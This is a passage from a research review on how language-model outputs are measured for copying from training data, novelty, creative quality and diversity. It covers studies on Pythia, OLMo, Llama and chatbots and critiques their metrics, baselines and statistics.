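The model seems to copy very little compared with the held-out text, but it copies more than people do when compared with the later text. The documents copied in full account for about 12 of the 29.94 tokens in the held-out mean, because each contributes an average of 500.5 tokens.

The model's text was less novel than the later human text for sequences of more than four tokens, and slightly more novel for shorter ones. Among pairs of tokens, 8% of the model's were new, compared with 5% of the human ones. For sequences of 10 tokens the figures were 93% and 98%, and for sequences of 100 tokens they were 99% and 100%. The caption to the paper's novelty curve reverses this pattern, which is almost certainly a mistake, because the abstract agrees with the percentages.

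These results appear to contradict RAVEN at both small and large n. Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models and training sets may be responsible, but the methods also differed. RAVEN used top-k sampling and a held-out baseline, and its held-out texts also included 100-word passages from the training data. With similarly restricted sampling, Pythia's text was less novel than the held-out Pile text at small n, as in RAVEN. Its mean match length with top-k sampling was between 8 and 11 tokens, compared with 30 for the held-out text, so it was probably more novel at large n, which also agrees with RAVEN. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the sampling settings and the choice of baseline.

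Contamination also distorts perplexity on held-out text. Lee and colleagues found that one published model had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with a near-duplicate in its training data and 23.6 on the rest.

The same problem can arise with any old, public human text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much human and generated texts overlapped with a large index of public text from before 2023. Human texts overlapped most in all five kinds of writing tested. But the human texts included news articles from 2007 to 2015 and old Reddit stories, which the index may also contain. Anand and colleagues reasonably interpret the overlap as closeness to human writing. Interpreting it as a copying rate would imply that people plagiarize more than language models do.

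### Model size and sampling

Larger Pythia models copied more. The mean longest match rose from 4.18 tokens at 70 million parameters to 6.19 at 12 billion, perhaps because larger models have more capacity to memorize. RAVEN had found no consistent effect of size across the four GPT-2 models, which covered a narrower range.

The sampling setting had a larger effect than model size. At temperature 0.5, only 71% of the 12-billion-parameter model's ten-token runs were new, down from 93%. To find out why, Merrill and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the last token of various runs in human text. For runs of more than ten tokens, its error was about half as large when the training data contained the whole run as when it contained only the part before the last token. Unrestricted sampling still leaves a lot of probability on other continuations, but a low temperature or a cut-off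 shifts probability towards the one seen in training.

Beam search, which tracks several partial texts at once and returns the most probable, gave the most extreme result. When it tracked eight, novelty was close to 0 even at n = 100. However, beam search without a prompt produces the same text every time, so this figure describes a single document that happened to contain a copied run of 408 tokens. Greedy decoding also produced only one text, and its longest match was 19 tokens.

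Many of the long matches were boilerplate. One 64-token run occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile and came from a standard software license, which a programmer would want the model to reproduce exactly. Another was a list of Linux sound libraries that occurs 213,000 times.

### Chatbots compared with people

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied copying in ordinary use. They gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta everyday writing tasks, such as a tutorial, a film review or a short story. They compared the outputs with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022, because the companies do not disclose their training data. They measured the share of each output's characters that lie in strings of at least 50 characters also found in the web text, excluding material from the prompt.

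On average, between 7% and 15% of a chatbot's text, depending on the model, matched existing text in strings of at least 50 characters. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so some matches are stock phrases. To see how much was memorized, Aerni and colleagues asked the chatbots for news articles about real events from before and after their training cut-offs. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so general newspaper language cannot explain all of it.

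The human baseline consisted of stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' cut-offs and that did not occur in the searched web text. For all three types of writing, the median human text had no matching string of 50 characters. But the mean overlap for film reviews was more than 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarized others. Excluding old documents prevents contamination, but it doesn't guarantee that people wrote the new ones from scratch. Reporting the median as well as the mean makes such cases visible.

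Even among the human texts, nearly all contained a matching string of 30 characters, since anyone who writes in English reuses common phrases, names and titles. As with captions, the sensible target is therefore the human level of matching rather than zero.

That level has to be measured on the same task, because copying varies between tasks. All the chatbots copied at least three times as much when explaining facts as when writing creatively. Encyclopedia entries had an average overlap of 27%, while half of the stories written for Reddit prompts had none. Temperature had a negligible effect, so the results for Pythia's sampling settings may not apply to chatbots.

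### Copying meaning in different words

Word matching misses paraphrases. If the training data contain "the dog ran along the beach" and a model writes "a puppy raced down the shore", every word pair may be new, although the two sentences describe almost the same scene. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched for such matches in the training data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training sets. Their method has three stages:

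1. Split the training data into passages of 512 tokens, compute an embedding for each, and retrieve the 100 passages closest in meaning to each output.
2. Cut the output into pieces of between 50 and 500 tokens and use a slower, more precise model to find the highest similarity between each piece and the retrieved passages.
3. Divide each similarity by the median for human text of the same kind and length.

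A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as new human writing is, and a higher result means it is closer. The third stage is needed because even human text that is not in the training data gets a substantial similarity score, which varies with the text's length.

When SmolLM continued 1,000 tokens of human text, its results were close to 1, and SmolLM2's were slightly higher. Both families wrote text closer to their training data when they had no prompt. Davydov and colleagues conclude that the models reuse training material over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested. That may be right, but closeness in meaning is weaker evidence of copying than a long verbatim match, because two people who independently explain how to boil an egg will produce similar texts.

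On general-knowledge questions, replacing the human baseline with a different set of accepted human answers changed which of two SmolLM2 models was more novel, although the main trends stayed the same.

Individual scores are also noisy. Two versions of SmolLM2 solved a problem about two cars with the same calculations and nearly the same wording, but one solution scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. Davydov and colleagues intend the scores for comparing large collections of outputs, not for judging single texts.

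### Novel nonsense

Random text is highly novel, so a low copying rate doesn't show that a model writes well. In RAVEN, every change to the sampling settings that made text more novel also worsened its perplexity under another model. Some of GPT-2's original sentences were grammatical but impossible, including one about a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml of liquid.

Semantic scores have the same weakness, since nonsense is far in meaning from everything in the training data. Davydov and colleagues therefore scored only correct answers, on tasks where they could check correctness. In one case, however, their automatic check accepted an answer that contradicted the reference. The question was what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer was that it passes through the digestive system. One model wrote that swallowing gum is not harmful and scored 4.88, far closer to the training data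 than human answers were. Another warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, which made its answer the more novel of the two, and the check accepted both.

For open-ended writing they had no such check, so they read 50 unprompted texts from each of four models and removed the incoherent ones. These made up between 0% and 16% of the texts, and removing them did not change the overall trends. Larger studies need to measure quality as well as novelty, and research on creative writing has since developed a way to do this.

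### Low averages and long copies

A model can copy a few long passages even when its average match is short. The smallest Pythia model had a mean longest match of 4.18 tokens, below the 4.74 for later human text, so by that measure it copied less than people did. But its longest copied run was 187 tokens, compared with 66 in the human text.

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, found the same pattern in models they had deliberately overtrained on 2,000 short passages of fiction. For each generated text, they recorded the longest run of tokens shared with those passages. Across three models, the average rose only slightly, from between 4.0 and 4.5 tokens before the extra training to between 5.5 and 5.8 after it. The longest match in any text, however, rose from 9 tokens to 40, though fewer than 2% of the texts had a match of more than 10. When Carlsson and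 colleagues blocked the models from continuing copied runs, the longest match fell to 8 tokens and readers liked the texts about as much as before, so copying was not the reason for the texts' quality.

Recent audits report low rates of long copying, but they measure different things. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, each with a paired human story. Between 0.4% and 0.6% of the generated stories shared a 13-word run with their human counterpart beyond what mismatched pairs shared. Because the study checked each output against only one human story, it could not detect copying from any other source.

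*Mimir* (2026), which describes a small language model, compared the model's answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English with 141 million training documents. It found only two matches of 50 tokens or more, both in English. The paper reports each match as a share of the documents in the relevant part of the training data, which gives rates of 0.000056% and 0.0000029%. If the two matches came from different answers, 0.2% of the answers contained a long copy. That is still rare, but it is thousands of times higher than the published rates and more useful to someone deciding whether to publish the model's output.

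## Scoring originality and quality together in creative writing

*GOT* (Brooks and Youssef, 2021) pointed out that high perplexity and low BLEU against the training text are flawed measures of originality in stylized text such as metaphors, because nonsense and off-topic sentences get the same scores. Good sentences can score as less original, since most grammatical sentences share some phrase like "she said that" with the training text.

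### A test for rare phrases

Brooks and Youssef proposed an originality test that allows common phrases and checks for rare ones. A program counts how often each fragment of two or more words in a generated sentence occurs in a corpus that includes the training data.

| Occurrences in the corpus | Status of the fragment |
|---|---|
| None | Original |
| One | Copied, and may need a citation |
| Two or more | Not original, but free to use |

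Fragments that begin or end with a word such as "the", "is" or "of" don't count. Repeats within one document or by one author count as one occurrence, so an author's catchphrase isn't free to use just because the author repeats it. A sentence fails if any of its fragments occurs exactly once.

Brooks and Youssef tried out the test by training a small network on 22,113 quotations containing metaphors and having it write 500 of its own. Only 32 failed, and Brooks and Youssef consider the other 468 original.

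The test is useful for finding possible plagiarism, but a pass is weak evidence of originality. A much-quoted line can pass because several documents repeat it. Brooks and Youssef present "Assumptions are the termites of relationships" as the network's work, but the metaphor is widely attributed to the actor Henry Winkler. The test also doesn't check whether a sentence makes sense, and their other examples include "This world is the rainbow of us".

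### What the harmonic mean does

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, combine newness with quality. If $o$ is an output's n-gram novelty and $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{2\,o\,q}{o + q}$$

(They call $o$ "originality" and the combined score "novelty". Most other researchers use "novelty" for $o$ alone.)

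Three invented outputs show how it differs from an ordinary average:

| Output | n-gram novelty | Quality | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New but poor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Moderate on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Excellent but copied | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean of novelty and quality can rank a poor output first, because high novelty makes up for low quality. The harmonic mean can never be more than twice the lower of the two scores, so a very low score on either one keeps the combined score low.

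Padmakumar and colleagues compute the combined score for each output and then average the scores, which matters for a generator that copies some of its text. Suppose half its outputs are good copies (novelty 0.1, quality 0.9) and half are poor originals (novelty 0.9, quality 0.1). Every output scores 0.18, so the average is 0.18. Averaging novelty and quality first would give 0.5 for each and a combined score of 0.5, even though no output was both new and good.

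### Results for OLMo and Pythia

The first version of the paper, *Beyond Memorization*, appeared in April 2025 and tested five models whose training data is public. Four were base models, two from the OLMo family and two from Pythia. The fifth, OLMo-7B-Instruct, is preference-tuned, meaning its developers trained it further to produce outputs that people prefer or that a reward model scores highly.

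Each model responded to 250 prompts for each of three tasks. In the story task, it continued a simple story from its first line. In the poetry task, it wrote one line that followed an instruction about content and literary devices. In the third task, it had to solve a practical problem using everyday objects in unusual ways.

OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the quality of each output from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. The grading instructions covered fidelity as well as coherence and correctness. Stories, for example, earned points for developing the characters and plot elements from the opening line. GPT-4o's grades correlated with human ratings at 0.53 for stories, 0.61 for poetry and 0.62 for tool use.

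The researchers used n = 4, 5 and 6, because almost all shorter runs occur in the training data and almost all longer ones are new. These are the OLMo results for n = 6, with the datasets' own reference answers for comparison:

| Task | Source | Quality | n-gram novelty | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Reference | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| | OLMo-1B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| | OLMo-7B | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
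| | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Poetry | Reference | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| | OLMo-1B | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| | OLMo-7B | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | Reference | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| | OLMo-1B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| | OLMo-7B | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

On tool use, the models and the reference have nearly the same n-gram novelty. The smallest model scores 0.74, but most of its solutions don't work. Nearly all of the difference in the combined score comes from quality.

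OLMo-7B's combined score, averaged over the three values of n, was 8% below the reference for stories, 30% below for poetry and 39% below for tool use. Padmakumar and colleagues meant the references to represent average human writing. The story references are a poor choice for this because they come from TinyStories, a collection written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The small gap on stories is therefore between OLMo and other language models.

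In poetry, OLMo-7B-Instruct scores far higher than the reference lines, but the two have almost the same quality, so the lead comes from n-gram novelty. This is probably because the training data contained many of the reference lines, the same kind of contamination that distorted Merrill and colleagues' first comparison of Pythia with human text. The best tenth of the reference lines had an average combined score of 0.99, slightly above the 0.95 of the model's best tenth, so the low overall average for the reference lines doesn't mean that people write unoriginal poetry.

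### Improving one score or both

When Padmakumar and colleagues raised OLMo-7B's temperature from 0.5 to 2, n-gram novelty rose throughout, while the combined score for originality and quality rose at first and then fell as quality dropped sharply. The best temperature was different for each task.

Changing the prompt had a similar but smaller effect, generally making the text slightly more novel and slightly worse. The methods tested were showing the base model highly novel examples, asking the preference-tuned model for novelty, and denial prompting, which tells a model to avoid elements of its earlier answers.

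Preference tuning was the only change that raised both originality and quality on all three tasks, although the first version tested it on only one pair of models. The October 2025 revision added OLMo-2, a newer family, and used better judgments of quality. It attributes the gains from larger models and further training to higher quality, and the gain from replacing OLMo-7B with OLMo-2 7B, a better base model of the same size, to higher n-gram novelty. The first version concluded that model text is less novel than human text, but the revised abstract limits this claim to "some base LLMs".

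Earlier research had found the opposite result for preference tuning, with scores on the Creativity Index falling after such training. The index scores text by how little its n-grams overlap with a large collection of web text. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the corpus, since they searched the models' own training data. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2026) found that the Creativity Index mainly measures variety of vocabulary and is very sensitive to how it is implemented, so the disagreement may have more than one cause.

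### How n changes the balance

The harmonic mean appears to treat novelty and quality equally, but it gives more weight to whichever is lower. The effect of a small gain in each is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial o}\left(\frac{2oq}{o+q}\right) = \frac{2q^2}{(o+q)^2} \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial q}\left(\frac{2oq}{o+q}\right) = \frac{2o^2}{(o+q)^2}$$

A small gain in novelty (o) raises the combined score $(q/o)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in quality (q). On the story task, OLMo-7B-Instruct had a quality of 0.85 and an n-gram novelty of 0.17 at n = 4, so this factor was about 25. At n = 6, its novelty was 0.68 and the factor was about 1.6.

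The choice of n can change a ranking. On the same stories, OLMo-7B-Instruct scored 0.058 above the story references at n = 4 and 0.044 above them at n = 5, but 0.007 below them at n = 6. A paper that reported only n = 4 would in effect have measured n-gram novelty with a small adjustment for quality.

### What expert writers noticed

A harmonic mean is useful only if its two inputs measure the right things. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether n-gram novelty corresponds to what experienced writers find original. They hired 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely and judge individual expressions, usually a clause or a short sentence.

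Half of the 100 passages in the main study came from stories in the *New Yorker*. OLMo 7B and OLMo-2 32B wrote the others from summaries of those passages. For each highlighted expression, three writers answered three questions:

1. Does it make sense on its own?
2. Does it make sense in context?
3. Is it unusual, surprising or otherwise original?

An expression counted as creative if the answer to all three was yes. The writers made 8,618 such judgments, including those in a small follow-up study. (An earlier version of the paper reported 7,542.)

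Saakyan and colleagues measured n-gram novelty as a perplexity. For each word, they took the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the model's training data and looked up how often the word followed that run. They combined these frequencies into the perplexity. Unlike the fraction of n-grams that are unseen, this measure distinguishes a phrase that occurs once in the training data from one that occurs a million times.

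Saakyan and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But even in the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, writers judged the expression not creative about 91% of the time.

The writers called a phrase original in only 7% of all judgments, so the 91% in the most novel quarter that they did not call original is slightly below the overall rate of 93%. N-gram novelty is still a weak filter. Someone who used it to search for creative phrases would have to discard about ten for every one worth keeping.

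A score based only on n-gram novelty would also miss some good phrases, since about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story. The words are ordinary, but the writer who marked it admired how it shows the narrator's emotional distance. In contrast, GPT-5 described a character saying morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which had very high n-gram novelty but didn't fit the passage.

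### Novelty and fit

In human passages, n-gram novelty had no detectable relation to whether an expression fit its context. In the models' passages, more novel expressions were less likely to fit. For each standard deviation increase in novelty, the odds of fitting fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2.

The same n-gram novelty can therefore mean different things in human and machine text, because a professional writer generally has a reason for using an unusual phrase, while one from these models is more likely to be a mistake. The steeper decline for OLMo-2 is surprising, since it is the newer and larger model. The comparison covers only expressions the models happened to write, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer pushed either model towards greater novelty.

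The follow-up study used five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. Writers' odds of calling an expression creative were about half as high for each model as for the human authors, and roughly the same was true of the OLMo models. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few passages, and the human authors set a high standard, since the *New Yorker* rejects most of the fiction it receives.

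### How much the experts agreed

The writers often disagreed about which expressions were original. They called an expression original in 7% of their 8,618 judgments, or about 600 times, and those judgments were spread over 589 different expressions. Most of these expressions must therefore have been called original by only one writer.

Saakyan and colleagues report agreement of 0.78 for originality and 0.72 for fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This version of the scale is calculated as if two people guessing would agree half the time, but they would agree far more often when almost every answer is "no". Two people who each marked 7% of expressions at random would agree on $0.93^2 + 0.07^2$, or 87%, of them, which converts to 0.74 on this scale. For fit, where the writers objected to 8% of expressions, the corresponding figure is 0.71. The reported agreement is only slightly higher than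 these chance figures.

This kind of disagreement doesn't invalidate the overall results, because a relationship can show up across thousands of noisy judgments. The statistical models also allowed for some writers rating more generously than others. But because writers disagree, one writer's rating of a single phrase is a poor standard for testing a text generator.

### Model judges

Saakyan and colleagues also gave the passages to language models and asked them to find the expressions the writers had marked. They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of a model's picks that were correct and the share of the writers' marked expressions that the model found.

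| Task | Random choice | GPT-5 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find original expressions | 9.6 | 41.3 |
| Find expressions that don't fit | 2.3 | 13.5 |

The other four leading models tested did about as well as GPT-5, while smaller models trained on the writers' judgments did worse. The writers disagreed so much that no judge could have come near a perfect score of 100, so 41.3 is a respectable result. The score for fit is much lower, though the writers' weak agreement may partly explain that too.

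A separate test used pairs of passages imitating famous authors, one written by a trained writer and the other by a language model. Expert readers tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 had found a higher density of original expressions. The Creativity Index also predicted their preferences, though slightly less well. The number of ill-fitting expressions that GPT-5 found did not predict the experts' choices. In a different collection, rated by ordinary users, those counts did predict which passage people liked less. GPT-5 may therefore detect lapses that bother ordinary readers but miss the ones that bother experts.

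### What the combined score repairs

The harmonic mean solves the problem Brooks and Youssef described, as long as the judge recognizes nonsense. It also gives a low score to text copied word for word. In both respects it is closer than n-gram novelty to the experts' definition of creativity, which required an expression to be original, make sense and fit its context.

Their definition is stricter, however, because originality could not make up for a poor fit. The harmonic mean allows some compensation. An output with a novelty of 0.9 needs a quality of only 0.35 to match the moderate output's score of 0.50 in the earlier table.

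The writers' judgments of originality also reflected quality. Only 3% of the expressions they called original made no sense on their own, and only 5% didn't fit. N-gram novelty doesn't account for quality, so the quality judge has to catch every strange phrase. The experts' results suggest that model judges are weakest at this, and that the strange phrases are concentrated in the text with the highest n-gram novelty. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* found that model judges' verdicts can also change when their instructions are slightly reworded.

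A judge that misses drift from the instruction can reverse a ranking. Suppose one poem follows its instruction and has novelty 0.5 and quality 0.75, while another is fluent but ignores the instruction and has novelty 0.9. If the judge marks the second poem down for ignoring the instruction and rates its quality 0.25, its combined score is 0.39, below the first poem's 0.60. If the judge instead rewards its fluency and rates its quality 0.5, its combined score is 0.64 and it ranks first. The two quality ratings differ by only one point on a scale from 1 to 5.

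N-gram novelty misses paraphrase, and better judging would not fix that. To detect paraphrase, a researcher could replace $o$ with a score based on Davydov and colleagues' search by meaning. This would help less with phrases like "Even when you're here, you're not here", whose originality depends on the surrounding story.

### Inferring the prompt from the output

Another way to guard against drift is to put the prompt into the formula. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, score an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

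$$\lambda_v \log p(x \mid y) - \lambda_o \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term is high if a language model can infer the prompt from the output. It is estimated by adding a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the output and measuring how probable the prompt is as the answer. The second term rewards outputs that the model would not normally write. Both terms are averaged over the number of tokens to reduce the effect of length. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_o$ set the balance between them.

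Here are some invented values, with both weights equal to 1:

| Output | $\log p(x \mid y)$ | $\log p(y \mid x)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and predictable | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Faithful and surprising | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Off-topic | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The surprising, faithful output scores highest, as intended, but the off-topic output scores higher than the predictable one. Adding the terms lets strangeness compensate for drift from the prompt, as the arithmetic mean does. Doubling $\lambda_v$ would put the off-topic output last. Franceschelli and Musolesi kept the weights equal in their experiments and instead rescaled each probability relative to the most probable token at that point, partly to stop the second term from dominating. An output could still score well by restating its prompt and then rambling.

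Franceschelli and Musolesi use the score to train models, and it needs no human ratings or separate quality judge. It doesn't search the training data, so "original" means only that the model assigns the text low probability. A rarely quoted poem could count as original even if the model had copied it.

Neither this score nor the harmonic mean measures how much outputs differ from one another. OLMo-7B-Instruct may have lost variety while gaining quality and n-gram novelty, and its combined score would not have shown the loss.

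## Base models and preference-tuned models

Researchers disagree about whether preference tuning reduces the variety of a language model's output in a way that matters to users. A preference-tuned model scores worse than its base model on most ordinary diversity measures. But a base model has only learned to continue text, so some of its variety comes from unusable answers.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on Meta's base model Llama-3-8B and its preference-tuned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model gave ten answers to each of a set of real user requests. A classifier grouped answers with equivalent content. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, graded each answer.

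| Model | Groups among ten answers | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (tuned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model produced 3.15 times as many groups, and the tuned model's average grade was 5.95 times as high. The ratio of grades is hard to interpret if the scale doesn't start at zero. Wang and colleagues followed the method of the NoveltyBench benchmark, which converts rewards to whole-number grades from 1 to 10. If they used the same scale, the base model's average grade of 1.28 means that at most 2.8 of its ten answers, on average, scored above the minimum, so the 8.13 groups can't have contained many good alternatives.

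### Counting only usable outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a score called effective semantic diversity. Only outputs that pass a validity test count towards it.

The study started with computer programs, because a computer can check them without a human or model judge. Its tasks came from 108 programming-contest problems, with everything removed except the description of the input. One task, for example, describes records of four decimal numbers and asks for a function that processes them. The model can choose what the function does. Each model wrote 32 programs per task.

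A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on all the test inputs. A function that adds the numbers in a loop therefore has the same meaning as one that uses a built-in sum, while a function that returns the largest number has a different meaning. For $K$ outputs,

$$\text{counting score} = \frac{\text{different meanings among the valid outputs}}{K}$$

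This is the joint count from the worked example with two changes: it compares meaning instead of wording, and it doesn't check for copying.

The validity test is lenient enough to pass a function that returns 0 for every input. A function that returns the sum and another that returns the sum plus one count as two meanings, although few programmers would call them two ideas. The score measures how many different working programs a model writes, regardless of whether they are interesting.

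Stories can't be tested by running them. For 100 prompts from WritingPrompts, Shypula and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini grade the quality $V$ of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both from 0 to 1. A pair of stories $a$ and $b$ scores

$$V(a) \cdot V(b) \cdot (1 - \text{Sim}(a, b))$$

and the score for a prompt is the average over 32 randomly chosen pairs. Quality is a weight here, not a pass mark, and it enters the formula twice. Two stories with a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.3 score 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. Two stories with a quality of 0.9 get about the same score even if their similarity is 0.92. A model that triples its quality can therefore lose almost nine-tenths of its variety without a lower score.

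### The effect of tuning

Developers usually tune a base model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers and learns from the reward each one gets. Shypula and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions from each stage. Some came from Meta and others from the Tulu project at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

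They report the differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{average for tuned models} - \text{average for base models}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the base models averaged 10 and the tuned models 16, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group, d would be 1.5. By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect. Each data point in this study is one model's average over all the tasks. Such averages vary much less than individual outputs do, so very large values of d are easier to reach than they would be if each output were a data point.

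| Score, base models against RL-tuned models | d for programs | d for stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantic diversity | −2.12 | −5.68 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +1.54 | +3.91 |
| Variety of wording | −0.66 | +0.73 |

Ordinary semantic diversity, which ignores quality, is far lower after preference tuning. For stories, it is the model judge's rating of how much two stories differ, and for programs it is a distance between embeddings. When the measure also accounts for quality, the tuned models score higher than the base models on both tasks.

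RL-tuned models scored higher overall because they wrote many more valid programs. But when Shypula and colleagues repeated the comparison using only valid programs, RL-tuned models produced much less varied programs than models that had only gone through SFT (d = −3.12). This check did not include base models, so it shows that preference tuning reduces the variety of an SFT model's valid programs, but not how either kind of model compares with base models.

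### What the raw story scores show

The paper's appendix lists the average story scores, out of 100, for each of four models. All four come from the same base model and received prompts without examples.

| Model | Quality | Ordinary diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu-3-8B (SFT, DPO and RL) | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
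| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta's version) | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The fully tuned Tulu model has about twice the effective diversity of the base model. The version tuned only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has slightly more effective diversity than the fully tuned model, with much higher ordinary diversity but lower quality. Tulu's later tuning stages reduced ordinary diversity and raised quality, leaving effective diversity nearly unchanged.

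Meta's version scores below the base model because the judge gave its stories low grades for quality, not because they are especially alike. They vary more than those of the fully tuned Tulu model.

The effect of preference tuning on diversity differs between developers. Across the three prompt formats that Shypula and colleagues used, preference-tuned Tulu models had higher effective diversity than their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons, while Meta's tuned models did so in only 2 of 12. "Preference tuning" covers many different training recipes, and an average over them hides this difference.

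The raw scores also suggest that the published effect sizes for stories are too large. The paper lists five RL-tuned models, which gives 15 comparisons with a base model. Ordinary diversity is lower after tuning in all 15, but effective diversity is higher in only 10. The effect sizes calculated from these scores are about d = −2.0 for ordinary diversity and +0.6 for effective diversity, whereas the published values are −5.68 and +3.91. The paper also reports a large gain in effective diversity from SFT to RL (d = 2.76), but the raw scores rise in four comparisons and fall in five. There is therefore strong evidence that tuning reduces ordinary diversity, but the evidence that it increases the variety of usable stories depends on the model.

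### The number of outputs

The counting score also depends on how many outputs the user can afford. Here are two invented models:

- The base model writes a valid program 10% of the time, and all its valid programs differ.
- The tuned model writes a valid program 90% of the time, but only ever writes five different ones.

With 32 outputs, the base model produces about three different valid programs and the tuned model produces five. With 320 outputs, the base model produces about 32, while the tuned model still produces five. Shypula and colleagues used 32 outputs throughout, so they measured what a user would get from a fairly small sample.

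Whether a base model's extra variety is useful depends partly on how easy its output is to filter. Someone who can test programs automatically might prefer the base model and discard nine-tenths of what it writes. Filtering stories would mean reading hundreds of bad ones, or trusting a model judge to do so.

### A problem with the pairwise formula

The counting score, like the unique share, tends to fall as the sample grows. This matters when Shypula and colleagues look only at valid programs, because one model may have written 5 and another 25. They therefore also give a pairwise formula, the share of all pairs of outputs that count as different. If a model expresses four meanings equally often, two outputs drawn at random differ about 75% of the time, whatever the sample size.

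As printed, the formula gives each pair of outputs a distance of 0 or 1:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Both invalid | 0 |
| Both valid, same meaning | 0 |
| Both valid, different meanings | 1 |
| One valid, one invalid | 1 |

The last row undermines the purpose of the score. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 16 are copies of one valid program and 16 crash. There are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, and 16 × 16 = 256 of them combine a valid program with an invalid one. The pairwise score is therefore 256/496, or 0.52, although the user gets only one distinct usable program. The counting score is 1/32, or 0.03. If the model replaced the 16 programs that crash with more copies of the valid one, its pairwise score would drop to 0.

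The formula for stories doesn't have this problem, because a story with a quality of 0 makes the whole product 0. Giving mixed pairs of programs a distance of 0 would fix the formula in the same way.

In the appendix, Shypula and colleagues defend the pairwise formula only as a remedy for unequal sample sizes and don't discuss mixed pairs, in which only one program is valid. When they restrict the analysis to valid programs, there are no mixed pairs, so such pairs can't explain the result that tuned models repeat themselves more. It's less clear which formula they used in the main comparison of programs. They write in the main text that they adopted the pairwise formula, but in the appendix they describe the counting formula as sufficient for most of their experiments. If they used the pairwise formula as printed, a model could have scored higher on effective diversity just by mixing failures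 with copies of one working program.

### NoveltyBench

A user who wants several suggestions usually reads them one at a time and may stop early. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, designed a score to reflect that behavior. Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts that should get different answers from different people. They wrote 100, such as "Tell me a riddle", and selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers each prompt ten times.

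They treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. To apply this rule automatically, they labeled 1,100 pairs of answers, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and adds it to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

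The classifier's error rate of about one in five comparisons can distort the number of groups. If the errors were independent, ten equivalent answers would form about two groups on average, and ten different answers would form five or six. Models' actual averages range more widely, from 1.76 to 6.74 groups, so the classifier is probably more reliable when answers are clearly alike or clearly different. Small gaps between models still deserve little weight.

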